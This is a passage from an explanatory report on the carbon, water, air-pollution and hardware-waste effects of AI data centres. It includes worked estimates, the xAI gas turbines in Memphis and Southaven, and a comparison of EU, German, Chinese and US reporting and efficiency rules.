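| Marginal plant, if gas | 876 GWh × 401 g | 351,000 |
| Marginal plant, if coal | 876 GWh × 948 g | 830,000 |

If the contract caused someone to build the solar farm, and the farm's output replaces gas power, the farm avoids about 351,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which cancels out the site's emissions. If the farm was already running, or its developer would have built it anyway, the contract only changes who can claim the solar power. The site's reported emissions are then zero, even though gas plants burn more fuel to supply it.

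Transmission limits can further widen the gap between average and marginal emissions rates. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) gives an example in which a company adds a 5-megawatt data centre to a small hypothetical grid. The grid's average rate rises from 0.6 to 0.72 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the location-based method assigns the site 3.6 tonnes an hour. But the whole grid's emissions rise by 9 tonnes an hour, from 27 to 36, which makes the marginal rate 1.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, three times the original average. The marginal rate is this high because of a limit on how much power one line can carry.

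The marginal method is the best guide to how much carbon dioxide a new data centre adds in its first few years. When Rhodium Group modelled faster growth in US data centres, existing gas and coal plants met 55% to 85% of the extra demand in 2030. Over a longer period, emissions depend on which new power plants companies build to meet the demand, and a marginal rate for today's grid can't predict that.

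Even location-based estimates can differ greatly for the same sites. A Harvard-led team studied 403 large US data centres that used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. The team's June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), put their emissions at 45 million tonnes, or 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, 48% above the national average. Borenstein and McDermott (2026) report in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* that the version published in November gives only 25.7 million tonnes. That is about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, below the national average.

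The lower figure is much more plausible. In the preprint, gas supplied 38.2% of the electricity and coal 15.2%. With the figures for gas and coal given above:

(0.382 × 401) + (0.152 × 948) ≈ 297 grams per kilowatt-hour

The preprint's claim that data centres are concentrated on unusually dirty grids therefore looks doubtful, at least for the United States as a whole.

### What companies report

Large technology companies publish both location-based and market-based emissions figures for the electricity they buy, and the two differ widely because these companies buy so much clean power. The IEA reports that the technology sector signed about 40% of all corporate renewable power contracts in 2025. Data-centre companies' contracts now equal almost half of the sector's electricity use. If all the contracted wind and solar farms were running, the sector's market-based emissions would be roughly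 110 million tonnes, compared with the 218 million tonnes that Allianz estimates for 2025.

Companies' reported totals are still rising. Amazon's emissions rose by 16% in 2025, or 11 million tonnes, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*, which implies a total of about 80 million tonnes. Bisnow attributes Amazon's increase mostly to building data centres. Six hyperscalers together emitted 171 million tonnes in their latest reporting years, 30 million more than the year before. These totals also include construction, equipment and, in Amazon's case, deliveries, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of emissions from data centres' electricity. Clean-power contracts do not reduce the emissions from making steel, concrete and chips.

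Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* applies regional electricity mixes to about 6,700 data centres, without accounting for companies' electricity contracts. It identifies Amazon Web Services as the largest emitter. The foreword is openly hostile to the company, but using regional mixes is a standard location-based approach.

Market-based accounting also gives companies little reason to choose the contracts that would help most. A megawatt-hour from an old wind farm lowers the reported total as much as one from a new type of geothermal plant that needs its first customer. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) describes buyers as under pressure both to eliminate reported electricity emissions now and to support technologies that the grid will need later. Some do both. The capacity covered by data-centre companies' agreements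 with planned small nuclear reactors grew from about 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, although the IEA doesn't expect the first reactors until around 2030.

### Why developers burn gas on site

Developers turn to their own gas plants mainly because grid connections are slow. Xie and colleagues note that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, while a company that already has a gas turbine can install it within weeks. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026, data centres worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation running and developers had planned about 114 gigawatts. Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States.

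Most of the on-site generation that Xie and colleagues documented for 2030 comes from simple-cycle turbines, which waste the heat in their exhaust. Combined-cycle plants use that heat to generate more electricity from the same gas, but they supply only about 1% of the on-site total. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises the average carbon intensity of AI sites from the grid's 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512.

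Xie and colleagues calculate that AI sites in Texas would emit about 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 if the grid stayed as it was in 2024. A cleaner grid would cut that to 10 million tonnes, but planned on-site gas power would raise it back to 16 million.

The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30% to 70% extra generating capacity. This covers breakdowns and maintenance but doesn't solve the problem of rapid swings in load. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated gas turbines supplying a training site and found that they had to follow every swing, which could damage them. Turbines also burn more gas per kilowatt-hour when they run below full power, as they often would at a plant with so much spare capacity.

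How much carbon dioxide this adds depends on how many of the plants open. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports an earlier BloombergNEF figure of 318 million tonnes a year from 99 proposed plants. The US power industry emits 1,485 million tonnes a year. BloombergNEF's newer figure of 345 million tonnes would add 23% to that, yet its report gives the increase as 10%. The lower percentage may subtract what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centres. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico's power capacity* puts the plants' emissions above 200 million tonnes even on very conservative assumptions, but this also depends on developers building most of the plants they have planned.

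Only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. The agency's forecast of 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030 implies far lower emissions. With 50% extra capacity, those plants could supply a constant load of 10 to 18 gigawatts. At 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be:

10 to 18 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 500 g ≈ 44 to 79 million tonnes a year

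This is a better guide to 2030 than BloombergNEF's figure of 345 million tonnes. BloombergNEF's report, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, is more useful as a warning about later years. Many developers describe their gas plants as temporary, but once they have paid for a plant, running it may be cheaper than switching to the grid.

### Could off-grid solar replace the gas?

Solar panels with batteries could provide power as quickly as developers want, according to Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). They modelled training sites across the United States, each with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and assumed that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas-powered one about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five.

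Solar power is expensive if speed has no value. In the Permian Basin in West Texas, the best solar design costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. Most of the expense comes from storing enough energy for the longest cloudy spell. But Newkirk and colleagues also count the rent the chips could have earned during construction, at $2.40 an hour each:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion for each year of delay

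The servers would use about 0.8 TWh a year before cooling. At the Texas prices, solar would add roughly $170 million a year to the electricity bill, so opening one year earlier would cover that extra cost for about 12 years. With the cost of delay included, solar was the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. This share fell to about 55% if gas plants could open in three years.

Including cooling, a site of this size would use about 0.9 TWh a year. Supplying it from an efficient gas plant would emit roughly 370,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A solar site would avoid these emissions because it burns no fuel, though in the model it goes without full power for up to 1% of the year.

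However, the estimated cost of delay is probably too high, because a company that knows its building will open late can buy the chips later or install them elsewhere. The cheapest solar design relies on direct-current equipment that nobody has yet tested at this scale, and large sites need hundreds or thousands of acres for panels. Developers' plans suggest that these obstacles matter. In the on-site supply that Xie and colleagues documented for 2030, gas provides 90% of the electricity, hydrogen fuel cells the rest, and solar none.

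### Do training and serving differ in carbon?

A kilowatt-hour used at a given place and time causes the same emissions whether it powers training or inference. Emissions per kilowatt-hour differ between training and inference because companies choose different sites and hours for them.

Location matters most for a large training run. A run using 310 GWh, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would cause about 159,000 tonnes of emissions at Tennessee's 512 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 13,000 at France's 43 grams. Developers could make training cleaner than serving by choosing a site with a clean grid or strong sun for solar power. In practice, they want hundreds of megawatts quickly, which makes on-site gas more attractive and could make training dirtier than serving.

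Serving can move between regions from hour to hour. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) proposes sending live requests to whichever region has the lowest marginal emissions, which are the emissions from meeting extra demand. Moving a megawatt-hour from a region where coal plants meet extra demand to one where gas plants do saves about 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If gas meets the extra demand in both regions, the move saves almost nothing, even if one region's average emissions are much lower.

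Time of day could make the electricity used for serving either cleaner or dirtier than that used for training. Serving peaks in the daytime, when solar power is plentiful on some grids, but it may also add to the evening peak in electricity demand, when gas plants often run hardest.

No operator has published separate carbon figures for training and serving across its fleet. If the electricity for both has the same carbon intensity, serving, which uses 45% to 65% of it, would account for 25 to 36 million of the 55 million tonnes estimated for AI-focused sites in 2025. Different carbon intensities would change that share. For example, if training and serving each used half the electricity, but training averaged 450 grams per kilowatt-hour and serving 300, serving would cause 40% of the emissions.

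### Does AI save more carbon than it emits?

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely, four times the data-centre emissions in its base case. This is the best-known evidence that AI could cut emissions by more than data centres add. The estimate builds on specific uses. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, for example, and better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. Satellite images can also help oil and gas companies find methane leaks sooner.

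The main weakness is that the 1,400 million tonnes depends on wide adoption, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure it. Companies would have to achieve a quarter of the savings to offset the base-case emissions. Rebound effects could cancel some of the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport. Borenstein and McDermott report that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026 that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

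These savings are also hard to credit to the data centres that companies are now building. Software that adjusts a building's heating or detects methane leaks can often run on small, specialised models, so most of its savings would probably be available without the much larger machines that train and serve chatbots and coding agents.

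## What are the effects on water, local air and materials?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that cooling US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 800 billion. Together these are less than 1% of US water consumption, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies.

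National totals can hide serious local effects. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a power station releases it, but a tonne of nitrogen oxides does much more harm beside a neighbourhood than in an empty desert. A litre of water also matters more in a town that is short of it.

### How cooling uses water

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down while fans pull outside air past it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water returns to the building to absorb more heat. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower that did all the cooling would evaporate roughly 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour the servers used.

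Evaporation in a cooling tower leaves minerals behind, so the operator must regularly drain some of the water and replace it. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return to it. A tower that takes in four litres, evaporates three and drains one has withdrawn four litres and consumed three. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) found in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* that the typical large data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws. The average for US public water supplies is about 12%, because homes and offices return most of their water through the sewers.

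Liquid-cooled servers use a closed loop, which is filled once and recirculates the same liquid. This doesn't necessarily save water, because the heat still has to leave the building. If the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower, the site can consume as much water as it did before liquid cooling. Dry cooling avoids this by blowing air over pipes, as in a car radiator. But a dry cooler can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so on hot days the operator may have to run refrigeration, which uses much more electricity.

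Better design can sometimes save both water and electricity. Berkeley Lab (2025) reports that its supercomputing centre, which uses outside air and cooling towers instead of refrigeration, cut the electricity used by non-computing equipment by 42% over two years. The changes save over 2 million kilowatt-hours and about 1.9 million litres of water a year.

### Water at power stations

Dividing the Berkeley laboratory's 2023 water totals by its electricity estimate of 176 TWh gives about 0.4 litres consumed on site and 4.5 litres at power stations for each kilowatt-hour. The laboratory's growth rates imply electricity use of roughly 300 TWh in 2026, which would mean about 1,350 billion litres consumed at power stations if water use per kilowatt-hour there stayed the same.

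The power-station figure depends heavily on hydropower. The estimate counts evaporation from reservoirs as water used to generate electricity, although many reservoirs also supply farms and cities and would lose the water anyway. ITIF adds that the laboratory leaves out on-site generation and contracts for power. Including contracts for wind and solar power would lower the total, because wind and solar farms consume very little water.

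Cooley and Shimabuku report that other studies put indirect water use at 2.4 to 12 times direct use. The ratio can be very different for a single company. Bluefield Research, a market research firm, estimates that power generation accounted for only 43% of Google's water use in 2024, or about 19 billion litres, which would leave about 25 billion litres for everything else.

Water use at power stations may also strain supplies far from the data centre. Kirsten James of Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, told Latitude Media that much of the electricity data centres use comes from areas exposed to water stress and drought.

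A hypothetical site shows the trade between water and electricity. Suppose its computing equipment uses 876 GWh a year, and switching from evaporative to dry cooling raises its PUE from 1.15 to 1.25:

water saved on site: 876 million kWh × 1.5 litres ≈ 1.3 billion litres

extra electricity: 876 GWh × 0.10 ≈ 88 GWh

extra water at power stations: 88 million kWh × 4.5 litres ≈ 0.4 billion litres

Dry cooling saves about 0.9 billion litres of water overall, but it adds about 32,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if the electricity emits 370 grams per kilowatt-hour. It would have to raise the PUE by 0.33 before generating the extra electricity consumed more water than dry cooling saved. The true threshold is probably higher, because gas plants often meet extra demand and an efficient one typically consumes less than a litre of water per kilowatt-hour.

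ITIF argues that hotter chips and denser racks will push operators towards new cooling systems that use little or no water. Cooley and Shimabuku, however, cite a study that put on-site water consumption at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour for AI data centres, five times the US average. They attribute the difference to AI servers' denser heat, but a kilowatt-hour produces the same amount of heat in any server, so the assumed cooling system probably matters more.

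### How much water does a chat use?

The claim that chatbots use a bottle of water comes largely from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), they estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length replies. For an average US site, they assumed 4 watt-hours per reply:

on site: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 litres ≈ 2 millilitres

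at power stations: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 (PUE) × 3.14 litres ≈ 15 millilitres

At 17 millilitres of water per reply, a half-litre bottle covers about 30 replies, and power stations use nearly 90% of that water. In 2024, the Washington Post worked with Ren's group and published a much higher figure of 519 millilitres for one 100-word email written by GPT-4. That figure was based on an assumed 140 watt-hours per email, more than 400 times the 0.3 watt-hours now typical of a short reply.

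Google's measurement for Gemini is far lower, at 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt in May 2025. Ren objected that this covers only water consumed on site. Adding the US average for power stations gives:

0.26 + (0.00024 kWh × 4,500 millilitres) ≈ 1.3 millilitres

Ren was right that the omission matters, since correcting it raises the total about fivefold. But the corrected figure is still about a thirteenth of the GPT-3 estimate and a four-hundredth of the email estimate.

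| Request | What the estimate includes | Water consumed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 reply, 2023 estimate | Site and power stations | 17 ml |
| GPT-4 email, 2024 estimate | Site and power stations | 519 ml |
| Median Gemini prompt, 2025 | Site only | 0.26 ml |
| Median Gemini prompt, calculated here | Site and average US power stations | 1.3 ml |

The French developer Mistral published a higher figure in 2025, 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply. This figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which also covers the manufacture of equipment. Mistral did not publish the electricity use behind it, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the wider scope.

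If each chat consumes 1.3 millilitres of water, ten billion chats a day would consume 13 million litres. That is less than the largest withdrawal by a single site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data. As with electricity, chat can account for only a small part of data centres' water use.

Claims about companies' water use can also mislead when they don't specify whether the water was withdrawn or consumed. Marks, MacCormack and Li (2026) write in *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* that Google, Microsoft and Meta's data centres "used" 2.2 billion cubic metres in 2022, mostly for AI. That is 2,200 billion litres, about two and a half times the Berkeley laboratory's estimate of the water consumed by all US data centres and their power stations in 2023. The figure is plausible only if it means withdrawals, including water that power stations took in and returned.

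### Where local supply is strained

Cooley and Shimabuku gathered data from Google, Microsoft and an academic study on water withdrawals at 65 large sites. Withdrawals ranged from about 1,000 to 14.6 million litres a day, with a median of 458,000. That median is 6.7 times the average for a large office building, although the industry often says that most data centres use no more water than one. The comparison is imperfect because the office figure comes from a 2012 survey of single buildings, while some of the data-centre figures may cover whole campuses.

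Annual averages also understate the strain on a water utility. According to Cooley and Shimabuku, a data centre's water use on its peak day can be 3 to 30 times its daily average, compared with less than 3 times for a hospital. A site that averages 458,000 litres a day could therefore need 1.4 to 14 million litres on the hottest day, when residents also use more. The utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that day, even if they have spare capacity for the rest of the year.

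The Oregonian reported in 2022 that Google's data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, had used about 1.3 billion litres of water in 2021, a drought year. This was more than a quarter of the city's water. By comparison, Ren (2026), in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, puts the supply of Los Angeles at about 600 billion litres a year, nine times the direct consumption of all US data centres in 2023.

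Reclaimed sewage can reduce demand on drinking-water supplies, and Bluefield Research reports that developers in Phoenix, Atlanta and Columbus are under pressure to use it. In Memphis, xAI promised to build a plant to supply recycled water to its data centre and other industrial users. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that construction has stopped with the plant partly finished. A local water group says completing it would cost another $100 million, and the city never secured a binding agreement.

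### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus 1 data centre in South Memphis in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in temporary gas turbines. By spring 2025 there were 35, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. They had the potential to emit 1,200 to 2,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs, can worsen asthma and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

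At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from before and after June 2024. They used a NASA instrument and a European one, removed cloudy readings and outliers, and adjusted for the weather. Average nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 3%. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a predominantly Black neighbourhood a few miles away.

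The 79% figure is the most widely quoted, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares the highest hourly values, and a single unusual hour can set a maximum. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air below them, so the readings are only a rough guide to what people breathe. Fu and Sun thought the changes probably reflected both xAI's turbines and heavier use of the nearby Allen gas plant, and noted that vehicles may have contributed. Comparing the area with similar neighbourhoods far from the turbines would help separate these causes.

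The evidence that the air was safe was also weak. A study for the city took readings at three places over two 12-hour periods and did not measure ozone. A University of Memphis professor used a model and found no threat to air quality, but he relied on data from xAI and conceded that there was "huge uncertainty". Neither the satellite analysis nor these studies can show how much illness the turbines caused.

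xAI did not respond to TIME. Its supporters argued that the turbines were legal and temporary and caused negligible pollution. The company's local representative had told a hearing that new units with pollution controls would make it "the lowest-emitting facility in the country". The county later approved 15 permanent turbines for backup, and the temporary ones left the site.

### The larger plant in Southaven

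xAI then built a larger gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2, just across the state line. According to Scientific American, state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines there by July 2026, up from the 27 xAI had acknowledged in January. The whole plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station, reports that the turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

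The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. If the turbines ran at full power all year, that would be 0.36 kilograms per megawatt-hour, close to the 0.33 implied by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's general figure for gas. The estimate is therefore plausible as an upper limit, but the turbines will emit less if they run less.

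In May, the NAACP estimated the potential emissions of 33 turbines at 2,508 tons. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. If the 5,000 tons covers all 69 turbines, both estimates come to between 60 and 80 tons per turbine, so the rise mostly reflects the larger number of turbines.

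Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The regulator later approved 41 permanent turbines, but these were still under construction as the first 12-month limits approached. On 30 July 2026, a state commission allowed 13 temporary turbines to keep running until the end of the year. The agreement lets the newest ones stay until July 2027.

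On 30 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. According to Stan, the judge accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but ruled that this did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". The same court had already rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the case. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The ruling does not establish how much harm the turbines have done.

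These problems don't affect every data centre. Ostrovsky notes that many are far from dense populations or get their power from the grid. But backup diesel generators are much more common than on-site gas plants, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures imply that diesel without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides as gas for the same electricity. Running a 100-megawatt site on diesel for 50 hours would emit about 76 tonnes, a quarter of what running it on gas would emit in a year. Using these generators to relieve the grid could noticeably worsen local air.

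### Putting a price on the health damage

Researchers estimate health costs with a series of models. They start with emissions, simulate how the wind spreads them and how they react in the air, and calculate the extra pollution people breathe. They then use risk estimates from medical studies to calculate the resulting deaths and illnesses, and put a monetary value on each.

For example, suppose a plant raises fine-particle pollution by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre for a million people. Assume that 9,000 of them die in a normal year, that each extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.6%, and that each death has a value of $12 million:

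extra deaths: 9,000 × 0.6% × 0.1 ≈ 5.4 a year

cost: 5.4 × $12 million ≈ $65 million a year

The cost estimate is proportional to every input, so halving either the risk or the value assigned to a death halves the estimate. The method also assumes that even small increases in pollution cause harm, and that a risk measured across large populations applies to these residents.

A study of the 41 permanent turbines planned for Southaven estimates that they would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. SELC (2026), a group of environmental lawyers who represent the NAACP in the case, released the study. It does not estimate the damage from the temporary turbines.

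*The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, has a much wider scope, counting air pollution from power stations, backup generators and chip manufacturing. It estimates that this pollution from US data centres could cost more than $20 billion a year by 2030, based on a simplified air-quality model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The upper estimate depends on rapid growth in electricity use and on how dirty the power stations are. It covers all data centres, so machine learning is responsible for only part of it. The estimate is more useful as a sign that the damage could be large than as a forecast.

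### Making and discarding the hardware

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study by Google staff, followed five of the company's TPUs from raw materials to disposal. The electricity used to run the chips accounted for more than 70% of each one's lifetime emissions. The researchers had access to Google's manufacturing and operating data, which outsiders rarely get.

Embodied emissions, those from making the equipment and buildings, are a larger share of the total when the electricity is cleaner. Nvidia estimates that making a board with eight H100 chips causes about 1.3 tonnes of emissions. Under the Berkeley laboratory's assumptions for training, a server with that board would use about 267 megawatt-hours in five years. That electricity would cause about 95 tonnes of emissions at 357 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for AI sites, but only 11 at France's 43 grams. Making the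 board accounts for about 1% of the combined total in the first case and 10% in the second. Counting the emissions from making the rest of the server, the network and the building would raise both percentages.

Manufacturing and construction accounted for 23% of industry-wide data-centre emissions in 2025, according to Allianz's figures. The share is this high partly because the industry is growing so fast. A company counts the emissions from making a new server in the year it buys it, but the server uses electricity throughout its working life.

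Replacing servers after three years instead of five would create more waste and raise their embodied emissions per year by two-thirds. It could still reduce total emissions on an average grid if the new machines did the same work with much less electricity and the old ones were switched off. However, companies that are short of computing power have good reason to keep the old machines running alongside the new ones.

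*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that generative AI could produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total from 2020 to 2030. The world generated 62 million tonnes in 2022 alone, according to the United Nations, and less than a quarter of that was documented as recycled.

Shipment data suggest that the total by 2030 will be nearer the lower end, or below it. Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States received 1.5 million servers with accelerators in 2024 and will receive 4.4 million in 2030. If each weighs 60 kilograms and lasts five years, about 90,000 tonnes of these servers will reach the end of their lives in 2029 and 264,000 tonnes in 2035. On the same assumptions, most of the waste from today's construction will come after 2030. The weight is a guess, and the calculation leaves out batteries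 and cooling equipment.

### Total load and location

Some of these effects follow the industry's total size, while others depend much more on where and how a company builds:

| Effect | What it grows with | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Water at power stations | Total electricity use | Types of power plant |
| Water on site | Heat from the servers | Cooling system, climate and local supply |
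| Air pollution | Electricity from burning fuel | Pollution controls, wind and nearby population |
| Embodied emissions | Machines and buildings made | Factories' electricity and service life |
| Electronic waste | Machines retired | Reuse and recycling |

The division between training and serving matters mainly for local effects. Large training sites concentrate cooling demand, and any pollution from gas burned on site, in one place. Serving is easier to spread across sites, but its load often peaks on hot afternoons, when evaporative cooling needs the most water.

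## What do reporting duties and efficiency rules do?

Reporting laws have so far produced national totals and efficiency ratios for buildings, but no separate figures for training and inference. Efficiency rules also focus on the building, so they can save a lot of electricity at an old site but little at a modern AI site, where nearly all the electricity already reaches the computing equipment.

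### What the EU collects and who can see it

The EU's reporting duty covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), their operators report to an EU database every year, directly or through a national scheme. Their reports include the site's total energy use, the energy used by its computing equipment, its water intake, the heat it supplies to others and its renewable energy use. PUE and similar ratios can be calculated from these figures.

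The list of required data has no entry for training, inference or energy per task. An operator that switched a whole site from training models to serving users would not have to report the change. The measure of server capacity relies on a benchmark built around CPUs, so it poorly reflects the capacity of a site full of accelerators.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, because the regulation makes every figure for an individual site confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced this clause to comments from Microsoft and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE in early 2024. Both proposed the same new article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The first draft already said the Commission would publish the data in aggregated form, but the new article also shields site data from freedom-of-information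 requests. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

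Most operators did not report at all in the first round. About 770 sites did, or 36% of those eligible, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. If that also means 80% of the sites, usable figures cover less than a third of those eligible:

36% × 80% ≈ 29%

Schmidt and Joyner's sources say Commission officials fear that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But almost two-thirds of operators failed to report even when promised confidentiality.

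### The new EU label

The Commission adopted a rating scheme for individual data centres on 21 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes a public label with two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for water use per kilowatt-hour. The label would also cover energy sources, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse heat. The EU database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027. Residents could look up a local site's efficiency, but Linklaters does not list total electricity use among the items covered.

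The EU may also set minimum standards for data centres. A public consultation ends on 14 December 2026, and the European Commission plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposes such standards for now because there are too few years of data to set them well. That concern is reasonable after such a poor first round of reporting, although the industry could do much to resolve it by reporting its data.

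### Germany, China and the United States

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act goes further than the EU rules. As passed in 2023, it requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The act covers sites of 300 kilowatts or more, and their operators must publish data each year and send them to a federal register. Operators that serve other companies must also tell each customer how much energy is attributable to it. This could help a customer that rents separate machines for training and inference to distinguish the energy used by each, but the act does not require operators to report the two separately.

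China relies mainly on PUE limits. A 2024 government plan aimed to bring the national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. It set a ceiling of 1.25 for new and expanded large data centres, and 1.2 for projects in the national computing hubs. Officials can apply such limits when they review a project's energy use before construction. Because PUE is a ratio, however, the limits do not cap a site's total electricity use.

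*Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) found that US technology companies have few, if any, duties to disclose in a consistent form the energy used to train models or the water used by data centres. A Senate bill from 2024 would have created a voluntary reporting system for AI's environmental effects, but Congress did not pass it. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill on reporting data centres' water use. The state's climate disclosure law requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report emissions, but only for the company as a whole.

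### The AI Act's energy documentation

The EU AI Act's energy reporting duty applies to models rather than data centres. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The public has no right to see it. Most openly released models are exempt, but the most capable ones are not.

A voluntary code that accompanies the act lists two figures to report, the energy used for training and the amount of computation used for inference in a benchmark, according to Tanner and colleagues. This comes closest to separating training from inference, but the two figures are in different units. Converting computation into electricity use requires assumptions about the chips, how many requests they process together and how long they sit idle. The regulator would also need to know how many requests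 the model answers. The training figure is also incomplete, because most research computing goes to experiments and unreleased models.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main information or limit | Who sees the data | Separates training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Operators of sites from 500 kW | Energy, water, heat and renewables | Authorities; the public sees aggregates | No |
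| EU label, July draft | Operators of sites from 500 kW | Grades for PUE and water use | Public | No |
| German act, 2023 | Operators of sites from 300 kW | Site data and PUE limits | Federal register and public | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of general-purpose models | Training energy and inference computation | AI Office, on request | Partly, in different units |
| Chinese plan, 2024 | New and expanded large sites | PUE limits | Reviewing authorities | No |

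None of these rules requires energy per task.

### Why a PUE limit saves little at AI sites

Lowering PUE from 1.15 to 1.10 while the computing equipment uses the same electricity saves about 4% of the total:

(1.15 − 1.10) / 1.15 ≈ 4.3%

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the March draft of the rating scheme, estimates that the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) in Europe is 1.6 and that the best current technology can achieve 1.2. In its example, lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves 25% of the energy.

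Older sites could save much more electricity than hyperscale ones, according to the IEA's figures for 2025. Data centres that companies run for their own use had an average PUE of about 1.9, and cutting it to 1.5 would have saved about 23 TWh. Hyperscale sites used far more electricity in total, but their average PUE was already about 1.13, and cutting it to 1.10 would have saved only 5 TWh.

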